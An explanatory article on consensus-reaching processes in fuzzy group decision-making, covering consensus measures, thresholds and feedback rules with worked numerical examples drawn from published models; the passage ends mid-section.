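# Consensus-Reaching Models in Group Decision Support

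## What a consensus-reaching process is

A consensus-reaching process is a procedure that brings the preferences of a group's members closer together before the group decides. In each round, a moderator, who may be a person or a program, collects the members' preferences, calculates how close they are, and advises changes or makes them. The rounds repeat until the calculated agreement passes a threshold the group set beforehand or the process reaches its limit on rounds, and then the group chooses. Researchers in decision analysis and in fuzzy set theory (the mathematics of statements that hold to a degree, such as "most people agree") have designed such procedures since the 1980s, mostly calling them consensus models.

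### The decision and the preferences

Every model needs two or more members, two or more options, and each member's preferences over those options in a form it can use for calculation. *A Cost Consensus Metric for Consensus Reaching Processes* (Labella, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of eight students who have to agree on Athens, Portsmouth, Belfast or Chengdu for an end-of-year trip.

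Members of a group can have different weights, which are numbers that set how much each member's preferences contribute to the group's. Cabrerizo, Pérez and colleagues note in *Group Decision Making* that someone can assign the weights directly or a formula can derive them from the preferences. Direct assignment requires a person with the authority to decide, for example, that the treasurer counts double. A formula doesn't, but it makes members' influence depend on the preferences they express.

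Preferences come in several formats. Here is how one student might express the same liking for Athens in each of them.

| Format | What the member gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A number from 0 to 1 for each option | Athens 0.9, Chengdu 0.5, Belfast 0.2 |
| Ranking | The options in order | Athens, then Chengdu, then Belfast |
| Reciprocal preference relation | For each pair, a strength of preference from 0 to 1 | Athens over Belfast 0.8, so Belfast over Athens 0.2 |
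| Ratio comparisons | For each pair, how many times as good, from 1/9 to 9 | Athens is 4 times as good as Belfast, so Belfast is 1/4 as good as Athens |
| Linguistic terms | For each pair, a phrase from a fixed list | Athens is "better" than Belfast, on a list running from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better" |

The ratio comparisons belong to the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. On its scale, 1 means the two options are equally good, whereas in a reciprocal preference relation 0.5 is neutral and 1 means a definite preference. Many consensus models use this second scale, and Labella and colleagues attribute its popularity to how simple it is to build.

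A ranking does not record how strong a preference is, so a student who barely prefers Athens and one who would pay double to go there hand in the same list. Pairwise formats do record strength, and they ask members to compare only two options at a time. However, they require more questions (four options make six pairs, ten make forty-five), and the answers can contradict each other. A student could prefer Athens to Belfast, Belfast to Chengdu and Chengdu to Athens. How well one member's judgments fit together is called individual consistency. Some models check it alongside agreement, because a group can agree closely on judgments that contradict each other. If members give their preferences in words, somebody has to settle the list of terms and what each one means before any calculation can start. Herrera and Herrera-Viedma (2000) make this the first step of the analysis in *Linguistic decision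 analysis*.

### Combine, then choose

The older way to turn a group's preferences into a decision has two steps. The first, aggregation, combines the members' preferences into one collective preference, usually with some kind of average. The second, exploitation, picks the option that is best according to that collective preference.

Suppose three of the students, with equal weights, score two of the cities. They give Athens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and Belfast 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Athens wins with an average of 0.6 to Belfast's 0.53, and the student who gave it 0.1 has to go there too. Athens would have had the same average if all three students had scored it 0.6. The two-step method treats the contented group and the divided one alike because it doesn't measure how far apart the members' scores are.

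Researchers put an agreement phase before the choice because members may otherwise feel that the result ignores them or, as Herrera-Viedma, Mata and colleagues (2005) put it in *An Adaptive Module for the Consensus Reaching Process*, that their opinions "have not been heard". Cabrerizo and colleagues add that such members might reject the solution.

Every vote leaves a disappointed minority, and people mostly live with it. The case for an agreement phase is much stronger where nobody can impose the result. A student who dislikes Athens can stay at home. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023) give the example of climate negotiations in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*. Each party has its own estimate of what it is reasonable to spend today against a future harm. If the common figure is too far from what a party finds acceptable, that party will not carry it out,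 and the policy fails even if the average was sensible.

### The loop

The agreement phase runs as a loop, and the three students are enough to show one turn of it.

The moderator collects the preferences and calculates a consensus degree, a number from 0 to 1 that is 1 when all members hold identical preferences. One simple method, among many, takes the members' average distance from the group mean for each option and subtracts it from 1. This gives 0.96 for Belfast and 0.67 for Athens, where the students' preferences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 away from the mean of 0.6.

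The level of consensus is then compared with a threshold, which the group has to fix in advance. Herrera-Viedma and colleagues suggest that 0.8 could be right when the consequences are important, and that a little more than 0.5 could do in other cases. If the students want 0.8 on each city, Belfast passes and Athens doesn't, so there will be another round.

The moderator then locates the disagreement with a second kind of measure, the distance between each member and the collective preference. The third student is furthest from the group on Athens, followed by the first. The moderator advises the third to raise their preference for Athens and the first to lower theirs. After a discussion, the third student moves from 0.1 to 0.4 and the first from 0.9 to 0.8. The consensus degree on Athens rises to 0.82, the loop ends, and the students choose Athens, which now averages 0.67, while Belfast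 remains at 0.53.

Athens was already winning before the loop started, so the round changed the third student's score for Athens but not the winner. A different round could have changed the winner. If the third student had stayed at 0.1 and persuaded the other two to drop to 0.5 and 0.4, agreement on Athens would have reached 0.84, also above the threshold, and Belfast would have won. Reaching the threshold therefore does not determine which option wins. That can depend on which members change their scores, and so on the feedback mechanism, the rules by which the moderator picks the member, the judgment, and the direction and size of the change.

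Members may also fail to converge, so models usually cap the number of rounds. When Labella and colleagues simulated several models on the eight-student problem, they allowed 30 rounds and set the consensus threshold at 0.85. If a group is still below the threshold after the last round, it has to decide for itself whether to choose an alternative without consensus.

The moderator was originally a person, normally one who takes no part in the discussion but knows the consensus degree in each round. Some schemes give the moderator a larger role. In Koundouri and colleagues' scheme, members first adjust to the people they interact with, and then the moderator puts one common position to the whole group and checks for consensus. The loop itself has changed little. Fujita and Smarandache (2026), in *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods*, still describe consensus decision-making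 in terms of the experts' opinions, a threshold, explicit iteration until the group reaches the threshold, and a final choice.

The loop does not fully address the complaint that prompted it. Herrera-Viedma and colleagues take their definition of consensus from a 1994 handbook for meetings by Saint and Lawson, which describes it as a state of mutual agreement in which the group has heard all opinions and addressed them to its satisfaction. The consensus degree, however, measures only how close the numbers are. A student who gives up arguing and enters 0.4 raises it as much as one who enters 0.4 after a change of mind.

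### Advice and automatic adjustment

In a large part of the literature, a program, rather than the members, changes the preferences. This method, called automatic adjustment, applies a formula to the initial preferences until the consensus degree passes the threshold, then returns the changed preferences and the choice that follows from them. Labella and colleagues, following an earlier taxonomy, divide consensus models into those "with feedback", where members receive suggestions and revise their own preferences, and those "without feedback", where nobody consults them.

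In the example of the three students, the two methods differ in who changes the third student's score for Athens from 0.1 to 0.4. Under advice, the student reads a suggestion to raise the score and can accept it, refuse it, or raise the score by less. Under automatic adjustment, the program changes the score and reports agreement, though the student may never learn of the change and still wants to go somewhere else.

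Automatic adjustment does not seem to produce consensus for a group that must live with its decision. The program returns a set of preferences that would count as agreement if the members held them. A moderator can offer this set as a proposal. Labella and colleagues use the set closest to the members' original preferences as a benchmark for judging processes in which members revise their preferences themselves. However, it is misleading to report the adjusted preferences as the group's opinion.

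The word "automatic" causes some confusion because authors also use it for a program that replaces the human moderator. Such a program may only advise, so whether a program moderates is a separate question from whether members keep control of their own preferences. Cabrerizo and colleagues describe several models that replace the moderator. The argument for them is that a human moderator can bring personal bias into the process, while a program applies the same rules to everybody, although someone still chose the rules, the threshold and the measure.

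### Where the models came from

Rounds with feedback are older than the fuzzy models. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced them in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, as part of what became the Delphi method for questioning experts. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts, through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists two more features: the answers are anonymous, and the group's answer is a statistical aggregate of the individual answers in the last round. These features were meant to limit the influence of dominant people, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform.

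Delphi therefore already involved collecting opinions, summarising them and repeating the process. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converged from round to round in most cases. But an agreement threshold is not a defining feature of Delphi, and its feedback usually consisted of statistical summaries for the whole group, whereas later models identify which judgment a particular member should change. The 1968 RAND experiments also used questions of fact, which have a right answer. A choice between Athens and Belfast has no right answer, so a member who moves toward the group's view is not moving toward or away from the truth.

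In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot modeled consensus using probability. Each member of a committee has a probability distribution for some unknown quantity, and the members pool their opinions until they share a common distribution, which the model determines explicitly. Koundouri and colleagues treat this model as the starting point for research on how group members update their opinions. It belongs to research on how opinions evolve, which Cabrerizo and colleagues distinguish from research on processes with a moderator. They credit the research on opinion evolution with much of the understanding of the dynamics, but consider the moderated approach more promising in practice.

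Group decision support systems brought computers into meetings in the 1980s. In *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*, DeSanctis and Gallupe (1987) defined these systems as combinations of communication, computing and decision support technology that help a group formulate and solve unstructured problems. They described three levels of system that differ in how much they intervene in the decision, and expected research to progress from simple menus of tools to rule-based systems that could take a group along highly structured paths. A program that decides which members should reconsider which judgments is clearly toward the interventionist end of this range.

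Early consensus measures treated full agreement as the goal, but groups rarely reach it, so they needed a usable idea of partial agreement. In 1985 the philosophers Barry Loewer and Robert Laddaga pointed out that people often speak of consensus without unanimity. Biologists, for example, have a consensus that natural selection is an important cause of evolution, though surely not every biologist agrees. Janusz Kacprzyk, a Polish researcher in fuzzy systems, supplied some of the mathematics in *Group decision making with a fuzzy linguistic majority* (1986), which gave "most" a numerical meaning and used it to define what a majority of the group prefers. In a separate paper that year, Kacprzyk and Mario Fedrizzi used this idea to measure "soft" consensus, which came to mean the degree to which most of the important members agree on almost all of the relevant options.

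Kacprzyk, Fedrizzi and Nurmi (1992), in *Fuzzy Linguistic Majorities in Group Decision Making and Consensus Reaching*, treat "most" as a matter of degree. In a group of three, all three members count fully as most of the group, two count to the degree 0.7, and one to the degree 0.3. They call full and unanimous agreement "utopian" and often unnecessary in practice. They were also responding to a series of results in social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective ones, showing that no procedure meets every plausible condition. They loosened the setting by allowing preferences that hold to a degree and majorities without a sharp cutoff, instead of looking for a better procedure. By then Fedrizzi, Kacprzyk and Sławomir Zadrożny had built the consensus measures into a working support system.

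The feedback models grew out of this. In 1996 Francisco Herrera, Enrique Herrera-Viedma and José Luis Verdegay paired the consensus degree with a measure of each member's distance from the group, so a moderator could tell when to stop and whom to talk to. In 2002 Herrera-Viedma, Herrera and Francisco Chiclana added simple rules that turn those distances into advice, so that the process could run without a human moderator. Their model also let each member use a different preference format, such as a ranking or a table of ratios, because it compares the positions of the options in each member's own solution. Models followed in 2005 for members with different vocabularies and in 2007 for members who leave some comparisons blank. Also in 2007, David Ben-Arieh and Todd Easton introduced minimum-cost consensus, the set of changes that meets the agreement conditions at the lowest total cost of moving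 members.

### Five members and one option

A small data set from Labella and colleagues is useful for comparing these ideas. Five members each score a single option between 0 and 1. With only one option, the group has nothing to choose between, so the example isolates agreement.

| Member | Score | Weight | Cost per unit moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.1875 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 4 |
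| 4 | 0.45 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |

The cost is for moving a member's score by one full unit, from one end of the scale to the other. Moving member 1 from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.6, and the same move by member 4 costs 0.1. Costs are in abstract units and can be thought of as the time or persuasion needed to change a member's mind.

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives the collective preference:

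0.375 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.0625 × 0.45 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.26

The weighted mean of 0.26 is lower than the unweighted mean of 0.38 because the two lowest scorers hold more than half of the total weight. No member gave the option a score of 0.26. Member 3 is closest, at a distance of 0.10, and member 5 is 0.74 away.

Each member's weight is their cost divided by 16, the sum of the costs. The members with the most influence on the collective preference therefore also have the highest cost to move, so any result from these figures reflects both influence and cost.

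## How agreement is measured and when it counts as enough

### Unanimity and "most"

Unanimity is the strictest standard of agreement. No two of the five members in the example gave the same score, so by this standard they don't agree at all. That would still be true if they all moved to slightly different scores between 0.25 and 0.27. A moderator therefore can't use unanimity to track progress from round to round, but can use soft consensus, which measures agreement as a number that can rise.

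To calculate how far most members agree on most of the options, as Kacprzyk's version requires, somebody has to turn the word "most" into numbers. Fedrizzi, Kacprzyk and colleagues (1992), in *A DSS for Consensus Reaching Using Fuzzy Linguistic Majority*, use a fuzzy quantifier, a function that takes a share x and returns the degree to which that share counts as most:

most(x) = 0 if x is 0.3 or less, 2x − 0.6 if x is between 0.3 and 0.8, and 1 if x is 0.8 or more

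Under this function, four fifths of a group is fully "most", half is "most" to the degree 0.4, and 30% isn't "most" at all. The cutoffs are a choice, and the same researchers chose differently in the paper that Kacprzyk and colleagues presented at the same workshop. There, one member out of three counts as "most" to the degree 0.3, compared with 0.07 under this function.

The program computes the consensus degree in three steps. For each pair of members, it finds the share of option pairs on which the two gave the same preference, giving more weight to relevant options. It then applies the function for "most" to that share. Finally, it averages the results over all pairs of members, giving more weight to important members, and applies the function again to the average.

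Suppose ten equally important members compare five equally relevant options, which make ten pairs. Nine of the members give identical answers on eight option pairs and all differ from one another on the other two. Any two of the nine therefore agree on a share of 0.8, which counts as 1. The tenth member gives answers that nobody else gives, so their agreement with each of the others counts as 0. Of the 45 pairs of members, 36 are among the nine, so the average is 0.8. The function turns that into a consensus degree of 1, which is full soft consensus, although one member disagrees with everybody on every option pair. If a second member did the same, the degree would drop to 0.64.

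Fedrizzi and colleagues describe a session in which ten people from a small community choose between a school, a movie theater, a shopping center and a swimming pool. The consensus degree starts at 0.8069, which they consider unsatisfactory, and rises in three rounds to 0.9232, 0.9934 and 1. Because "most" was meant to allow some disagreement, one person could still want something else entirely when the value reaches 1.

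In its basic form, the method also counts two members as agreeing on a pair of options only if they state exactly the same strength of preference, so 0.80 and 0.79 count as a disagreement. Kacprzyk and colleagues mention extensions that give credit for near agreement. The measures that dominate the later literature are instead based on distances between preferences.

### Four ways to measure distance

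Consensus measures based on distance belong to two families. In one, the program compares each member with the collective preference. In the other, it compares the members with each other. Each family has a version that averages the distances and a version that takes the largest. Write xᵢ for the score of member i, wᵢ for that member's weight (the weights sum to 1), c for the collective preference and n for the number of members. The four distances are then:

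- average distance to the collective preference: the sum over all members of wᵢ × |xᵢ − c|
- largest distance to the collective preference: the largest value of |xᵢ − c|
- average distance between pairs of members: the sum over all pairs of (wᵢ + wⱼ)/(n − 1) × |xᵢ − xⱼ|
- largest gap between any two members: the largest value of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

García-Zamora, Dutta and Martinez introduced the largest gap as a measure in *Mutual Consensus and its Application in Minimum Cost Consensus Models* (2025) and called it "mutual consensus". For all four measures, the consensus degree is 1 minus the distance.

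In the running example, the collective preference is 0.26, and the five members are 0.26, 0.17, 0.10, 0.19 and 0.74 away from it. The sum of these distances, each multiplied by the member's weight, is 0.259. Among the pairs, members 1 and 5 contribute the most. They are one unit apart and have a combined weight of 0.5.

| Measure | Distance | Consensus degree |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the collective preference | 0.259 | 0.74 |
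| Average distance between pairs | 0.459 | 0.54 |
| Largest distance to the collective preference | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Largest gap between two members | 1 | 0 |

Depending on the measure, the same five scores can be three quarters of the way to full agreement or far from it, so a consensus degree means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

Weights account for part of the difference. An earlier measure averaged the distances to the collective preference without weights, which would give 0.71 here. Labella and colleagues added the weights because they think important members should contribute more to consensus. They argue that if a member with a weight of 0.9 is close to the collective preference, consensus is almost acceptable. But such a member is always close to the collective preference, because their score makes up nine tenths of it. Suppose this member gives an option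 1 and four others, who share the remaining weight equally, all give it 0. The collective preference is 0.9 and the weighted average distance to it is only 0.18, so the consensus degree is 0.82 even though one member is completely opposed to everybody else. A measure based on the weighted average distance between pairs of members gives 0.075 for the same group.

### How averages hide a dissenter

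An average lets small distances make up for a large one, so researchers call such measures compensatory. Suppose nine of ten students, all with equal weights, score Athens 0.8 and the tenth scores it 0. The mean is 0.72. Nine students are 0.08 away from it and one is 0.72 away, so the average distance is 0.144 and the consensus degree, one minus that, is 0.856. With a threshold of 0.85, the group counts as having agreed. Using the average distance between pairs of students instead gives 0.84, just below the threshold, and using the largest distance between any two students gives 0.2.

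The effect grows with group size. If one member scores an option 0 and all the others score it 1, the average distance to the mean is 2(n − 1)/n², and the consensus degree is one minus that distance. In groups of thirteen or more, the consensus degree exceeds 0.85 even if the dissenter never changes their score, and in a group of a hundred it is 0.98. Many recent models are designed for groups of hundreds or thousands, where one person's objection barely changes the consensus degree.

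An average can hide a lone objector, and whether that is a fault depends on what the group needs. If the decision only requires broad support, one objector in a hundred should not block it, and an average is a reasonable summary. If every member has to carry out the decision, the objector is the one the moderator most needs to know about. Labella and colleagues take the second view and say that compensatory models do not obtain "genuine agreement".

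### What a bound on the largest gap guarantees

García-Zamora and colleagues prove that the largest gap is the most demanding of the four measures. If no two members are more than α apart, the other three distances are also at most α.

Any reasonable average of the scores lies between the lowest and the highest, which are at most α apart, so no member can be more than α away from the collective preference. The average distance to the collective preference is a weighted average of these distances, so it can't exceed α either. The same holds for the average distance between pairs of members, because the weights given to the pairs also sum to 1. A group that wants 0.85 on all four measures only has to check that its highest and lowest scores are no more than 0.15 apart, and it can do so without choosing any weights.

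Labella and colleagues warn that being close to the collective preference does not always ensure enough agreement among the members. If every member is within α of the collective preference, two members on opposite sides of it can be up to 2α apart. For the running example, they calculated a set of revised scores in which everybody is within 0.2 of the collective preference of 0.18: 0, 0.09, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.38. The largest gap between members is 0.38, and the average distance between pairs is 0.23. A group that wanted a consensus degree of 0.8 would reach it if it measured distances to the collective preference, but not if it measured distances between members.

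García-Zamora and colleagues also describe their measure as stronger than any other in the literature, which is a broader claim than they prove. For example, if three members score an option 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the largest gap is 0.02, but a soft consensus degree that counts exact matches would be 0 because no two scores match.

The largest gap also has weaknesses as a guide for a moderator. If members 2, 3 and 4 of the running example moved to 0.26, most people would say the group had made progress, but the largest gap would still be 1 because members 1 and 5 hadn't moved. The largest gap also ignores weights, so the member with a weight of 0.0625 can keep the group below its threshold as easily as the member with 0.375. It works best as a final check, alongside an average that shows movement between rounds.

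### Agreement on pairs, options and the whole table

With reciprocal preference relations, each member gives a table of pairwise judgments, and the program can measure agreement at three levels. Labella and colleagues give an example with three options, here called A, B and C, and three members weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. The last column is 1 minus the weighted average distance to the collective preference.

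| Judgment | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Collective | Consensus degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| A over C | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| B over C | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The degree of agreement for an option is the average over the pairs that include it, which gives 0.64 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.58 for C. The overall degree is the average over all pairs, 0.63. The degrees for pairs and options show where the members disagree. Here they disagree most about A against C, so a moderator would start the discussion with that pair.

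The overall figure looks moderate, even though member 1 ranks the options A, B, C and the other two rank them in reverse, C, B, A. If the decision were minor and the group had followed the suggestion of Herrera-Viedma and colleagues that a little more than 0.5 could be enough, it would have stopped here.

A member's overall figure can also hide a disagreement. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A dynamic feedback mechanism with attitudinal consensus threshold for minimum adjustment cost*, use an example in which four experts assess four emergency plans on three criteria, and they calculate the three levels separately for each expert. The fourth expert is closest to the group overall, at 0.917, but also made the judgment furthest from the group of all 48, with a degree of 0.69 on how well the second plan is supplied with materials and equipment. A moderator who checked only the overall figures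 would miss this disagreement.

### Close numbers and opposite rankings

All four distances compare preference values, so a group that has to choose one option can have a high consensus degree even when its members prefer different ones. Suppose two students compare Athens with Belfast, and their preferences for Athens are 0.52 and 0.48. The largest gap is 0.04, so the consensus degree is at least 0.96 under all four measures. But the students prefer different cities, and their collective preference of 0.5 favors neither.

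Larger disagreements can also pass. When members score the options separately, one can give Athens 0.55 and Belfast 0.45 while another gives Athens 0.40 and Belfast 0.60. These two prefer different cities, but if no two members are more than 0.15 apart on any option, the group meets a threshold of 0.85 on the strictest of the four measures. A student who gives Athens 0.9 and Belfast 0.8 and one who gives them 0.2 and 0.1 both prefer Athens, but they fail the same threshold because their scores for each city differ by 0.7.

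Agreement can be measured by comparing the positions of the options in the members' rankings, as the 2002 feedback model of Herrera-Viedma, Herrera and Chiclana does. Tang, Zhou and colleagues take the same approach in *Ordinal consensus measure with objective threshold for heterogeneous large-scale group decision making*, for large groups whose members express their preferences in different formats. Rankings lose the strength of preference, though, so if there are only two options, two members who are almost indifferent between them count as fully opposed when they rank them in opposite order.

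Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *An attitudinal consensus degree to control feedback mechanism in group decision making*, still use numbers, but in a formula that is sensitive to direction. They compare a member's judgment with the collective judgment and with its opposite, in which the case for and the case against are swapped. The similarity is the member's distance to the opposite divided by the sum of the member's distances to both. It is above 0.5 if the member is nearer to the group than to its opposite.

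In their example, a home appliance company is choosing a supplier, and members give one range for how well a supplier meets a criterion and another for how badly it fails it. On the second supplier's product quality, one expert gives 0.5 to 0.6 for and 0.2 to 0.3 against, while the group as a whole gives about 0.28 to 0.38 for and 0.45 to 0.55 against. Plain distance would give an agreement of 0.76, but the formula gives 0.21. The formula would also give 0 to the students with 0.52 and 0.48, because their judgments are exact opposites. For two people with such weak preferences, 0 is as misleading as the 0.96 that plain distance gives. A moderator would do better to report the distance and the ranking separately than to combine them in one number.

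### What justifies the threshold

Labella and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85 for all six models they simulated on the eight-student problem. They describe it as fixed a priori but don't argue for the value. One model measures agreement differently from the other five, so it had more than twice as far to go to reach the threshold. For the same initial preferences, it calculated a starting consensus degree of 0.59, while the others calculated 0.75.

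According to Sun and colleagues, the moderator usually sets the consensus threshold based on experience and knowledge. They compare it with voting rules, which require more than half of the electoral votes in a US presidential election and two thirds of the votes for election to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The comparison shows that groups can reasonably want different thresholds, but it doesn't help a group choose one. More than half is a natural threshold for votes because two candidates can't both have it. There is no similar reason to set a consensus threshold at an average distance of 0.15 from the mean.

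Even with a fixed threshold, a group can pass or fail depending on how it combines its members' degrees of agreement. In the supplier example of Wu and colleagues, the four experts' overall agreement with the group is 0.725, 0.708, 0.635 and 0.707, and the threshold is 0.7. If every expert has to reach the threshold, the group fails because the lowest degree is 0.635. It also fails, narrowly, if the mean is used (0.694), but passes if the highest degree is used (0.725). Wu and colleagues let the group move continuously between these rules by setting a parameter for its attitude, from pessimistic (the lowest degree decides) to optimistic (the highest does).

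Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to the threshold itself. They sort the members' consensus degrees and average them with weights that depend on the group's attitude, so the threshold can lie anywhere between the lowest degree and the highest. The moderator asks every member below the threshold to move toward the collective preference. In the emergency-plan example, the four experts start with consensus degrees of 0.861, 0.885, 0.904 and 0.917. The table gives the number of experts below the threshold and the total adjustment needed to reach it.

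| Threshold | Experts asked to change | Total adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.861 | 0 | 0 |
| up to 0.885 | 1 | up to 1.51 |
| up to 0.904 | 2 | up to 3.42 |
| up to 0.917 | 3 | up to 4.81 |
| 0.972 | 4 | 18.21 |

Raising the threshold from 0.861 to 0.917 costs 4.81, of which the expert furthest from the group bears 3.37. Raising it by about the same amount again, to 0.972, costs another 13.40. Some experts below the threshold don't have to change anything, because the others' changes move the collective preference close enough to theirs. These figures come from one constructed example, but the pattern is what one would expect, since a higher threshold leaves more members below it and requires larger changes from those who were already below.

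A table like this lets a group see what a threshold would require before choosing it, which most models don't offer. The threshold still depends on the attitude the group picks and on how divided the group already is, although Sun and colleagues say they obtain it objectively. Suppose half the members score an option 0 and the other half score it 1, with equal weights. Everybody is 0.5 away from the mean, so the lowest and highest consensus degrees and every threshold between them are 0.5, and the group passes immediately whatever its attitude. Sun and colleagues also note that consensus does not guarantee a correct decision, because most members may be wrong. They would still require agreement in some cases, such as when business partners share the losses or surgeons plan an operation.

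The most principled proposal for setting a consensus threshold uses chance as the baseline. *Determining consensus thresholds for group decision making with preference relations* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) calculates the consensus degree expected from random preferences. The members then decide how much better than random the group's agreement should be, which determines the threshold.

If every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, two random scores differ by a third on average, so the average distance between pairs gives a consensus degree of 0.67. The average distance to the mean, with equal weights, gives 0.83 for two members, 0.78 for five and about 0.75 for a large group. A threshold of 0.85 on the second measure is therefore barely above chance for two members and moderately demanding for a large group. A threshold slightly above 0.5 is below chance on both measures. The five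 members of the running example reach 0.71 with equal weights, below the 0.78 expected from five random scores.

The level of agreement expected by chance can rule out thresholds that are too low, but it doesn't determine how far above that level a group should aim. Wang and colleagues leave that choice to the members, so their method replaces one judgment with another that is easier to make. None of these rules bases the threshold on the purpose of the agreement. Doing so would require evidence on how far a member can be from the collective preference and still carry out the decision, and that distance probably differs between a school trip and a climate treaty.

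## How members are told what to change

When the consensus degree is below the threshold, the group holds another round. The feedback mechanism uses identification rules and direction rules to work out what each member should change, since the consensus degree alone doesn't show this. Identification rules pick out the members, options and pairs of options that account for the disagreement. Direction rules determine whether a member should raise, lower or keep a judgment.

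### From rankings to single pairs

The 2002 model by Herrera-Viedma, Herrera and Chiclana compares each member's ranking of the options with the collective ranking. If the group ranks an option higher than the member does, the program advises the member to raise their judgments about that option. If the group ranks it lower, the program advises lowering them, and if the positions match, the member keeps them.

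The three members' pairwise judgments in the previous section show a limit of this rule. Member 1 ranks the options A, B, C, while the collective preference ranks them C, A, B. Member 1 would be told to raise C and lower both A and B. This advice is clear for the comparisons with C, but it gives no guidance on A against B, because lowering one option in that comparison raises the other.

Later models avoid the problem by giving advice on one pair at a time. Mata, Martínez and Herrera-Viedma (2009), in *An Adaptive Consensus Support Model for Group Decision-Making Problems*, compare the member's value for each pair with the collective value. A member whose value is below the collective value should raise it, and a member whose value is above should lower it. Members answer in words, so the program first converts each phrase to a position on a common scale.

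In their example, eight experts compare four brands of wine and judge each pair in both directions, giving 96 judgments to check in every round. A human moderator could hardly check them all during a meeting. Software can measure the agreement, find which judgments to change and issue the advice. The members still have to explain their judgments, because the program processes only their numbers. Even a group that gets all its advice from a program may therefore want someone to chair the discussion.

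### One round with three members

The three members agree least on A against C, where the consensus degree is 0.55, so the moderator starts with that pair.

The next step is to find the member whose preference for A over C is furthest from the collective preference. The members' preferences are 0.99, 0.03 and 0.02, and their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, so the collective preference is 0.386. Member 1 is furthest from it, at a distance of 0.60, compared with 0.36 for member 2 and 0.37 for member 3. Member 1's preference is above the collective value, so under the direction rule member 1 should lower it.

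The direction rule leaves the size of the change open. In the simulations by Labella and colleagues, a member who accepts a suggestion changes the judgment by 0.05. A fixed step is simple, but it can carry a member who is already close to the group past the collective value. Many models use a retention rate instead, which is the share of the current value that the member keeps. Labella and colleagues use 0.8 for one of their models, and with that rate the advice to member 1 is:

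0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.386 = 0.87

The formula gives larger changes to members who are further from the group, and it can't overshoot. *Consistency and Consensus Driven for Hesitant Fuzzy Linguistic Decision Making* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of formula to contradictions within one member's judgments, moving the member toward a consistent version of their own table rather than toward the group. Its program, which is available to the public through an online portal, makes the changes automatically.

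If member 1 accepts, the consensus degree on the pair rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and the overall degree from 0.63 to 0.65. The collective value moves in the same direction as member 1's value, falling from 0.386 to 0.341, so member 1's change of 0.12 brings them only 0.08 closer to the group.

If all three members apply the formula to this pair instead, their preferences become 0.87, 0.10 and 0.09, the collective value stays at 0.386 and the consensus degree reaches 0.64. When only the member furthest away is asked to change, that member therefore loses influence over the outcome as well as some of their original preference.

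The advice also makes member 1's preferences less consistent with each other. Member 1 prefers A to B at 0.87 and B to C at 0.91, so the preference for A over C should be at least 0.91, but the advice has lowered it to 0.87. If member 1 also follows the formula on B against C, which lowers 0.91 to 0.81, the three preferences become almost exactly consistent again. A program that advises on one pair at a time needs a separate consistency check to detect this problem. Herrera-Viedma, Alonso and colleagues (2007), in *A Consensus Model for Group Decision Making with Incomplete Fuzzy Preference Relations*, base the advice on both consensus and consistency.

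### Many changes early, few later

The 2002 model searches for disagreement in the same way in every round. In the adaptive module that Herrera-Viedma and colleagues proposed in 2005, the search depends on how much agreement the group has reached. When agreement is low, the program prompts every member to revise every pair on which the consensus degree is below the threshold. When agreement is higher, it prompts only members who are far from the group on both a disputed option and the particular pair. When agreement is close to the threshold, it prompts only those who are also far from the group overall.

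Asking everybody to change at the start saves time, since a divided group needs many changes and a nearly united one needs few. Herrera-Viedma and colleagues give another reason. If only some members had to change in the first rounds, the others could steer the process toward their own opinions, which the researchers call the "tyranny of the majority". The figures for A against C support this, since the collective value shifts toward the two members who already agree when only member 1 changes.

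Mata and colleagues developed the module further and applied it to the wine example. A supermarket wants to buy 10,000 bottles of one brand, and the eight experts need a consensus degree of 0.75. They start at 0.633, which counts as very low. The program finds seven judgments on which agreement is below average and asks all eight experts to change all seven, 56 changes in total. The consensus degree rises to 0.726, and the program switches to its narrowest search, asking four of the experts for ten changes in total. These raise the consensus degree to 0.756, and the process ends.

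The experts in this example make every change the program suggests. The example also doesn't include a run with a fixed rule on the same preferences, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive search saves. The experts move by one term on their own scales, but some scales have five terms and others nine, so the same advice moves an expert with five terms twice as far as one with nine.

The benefit of an adaptive search depends on where the group puts the cutoffs between low and high agreement. Suppose the three members have an agreement of 0.63 and the threshold is 0.75. The 2005 paper suggests cutoffs at half and two thirds of the threshold, here 0.375 and 0.5, so 0.63 counts as high agreement. With the cutoffs from the wine example, 0.65 and 0.72, the same agreement counts as very low and the group gets the broadest search. In the narrow search, only member 1 is asked to change anything,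 on the two pairs that involve C. In the 2009 version of the broad search, all three members are asked to change both pairs, which makes six changes instead of two.

The lower cutoffs are hard to defend, because two random scores agree to 0.67 on average. Even if a group answered at random, the program would start with the narrow search, so the protection against a majority steering the first rounds would hardly ever apply.

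### Advice from the group or from a trusted member

Most models direct members toward the collective preference, which often isn't the preference of any member. In the three-member group, nobody's preference for A over C is 0.386, so nobody can explain to member 1 why that value would be right.
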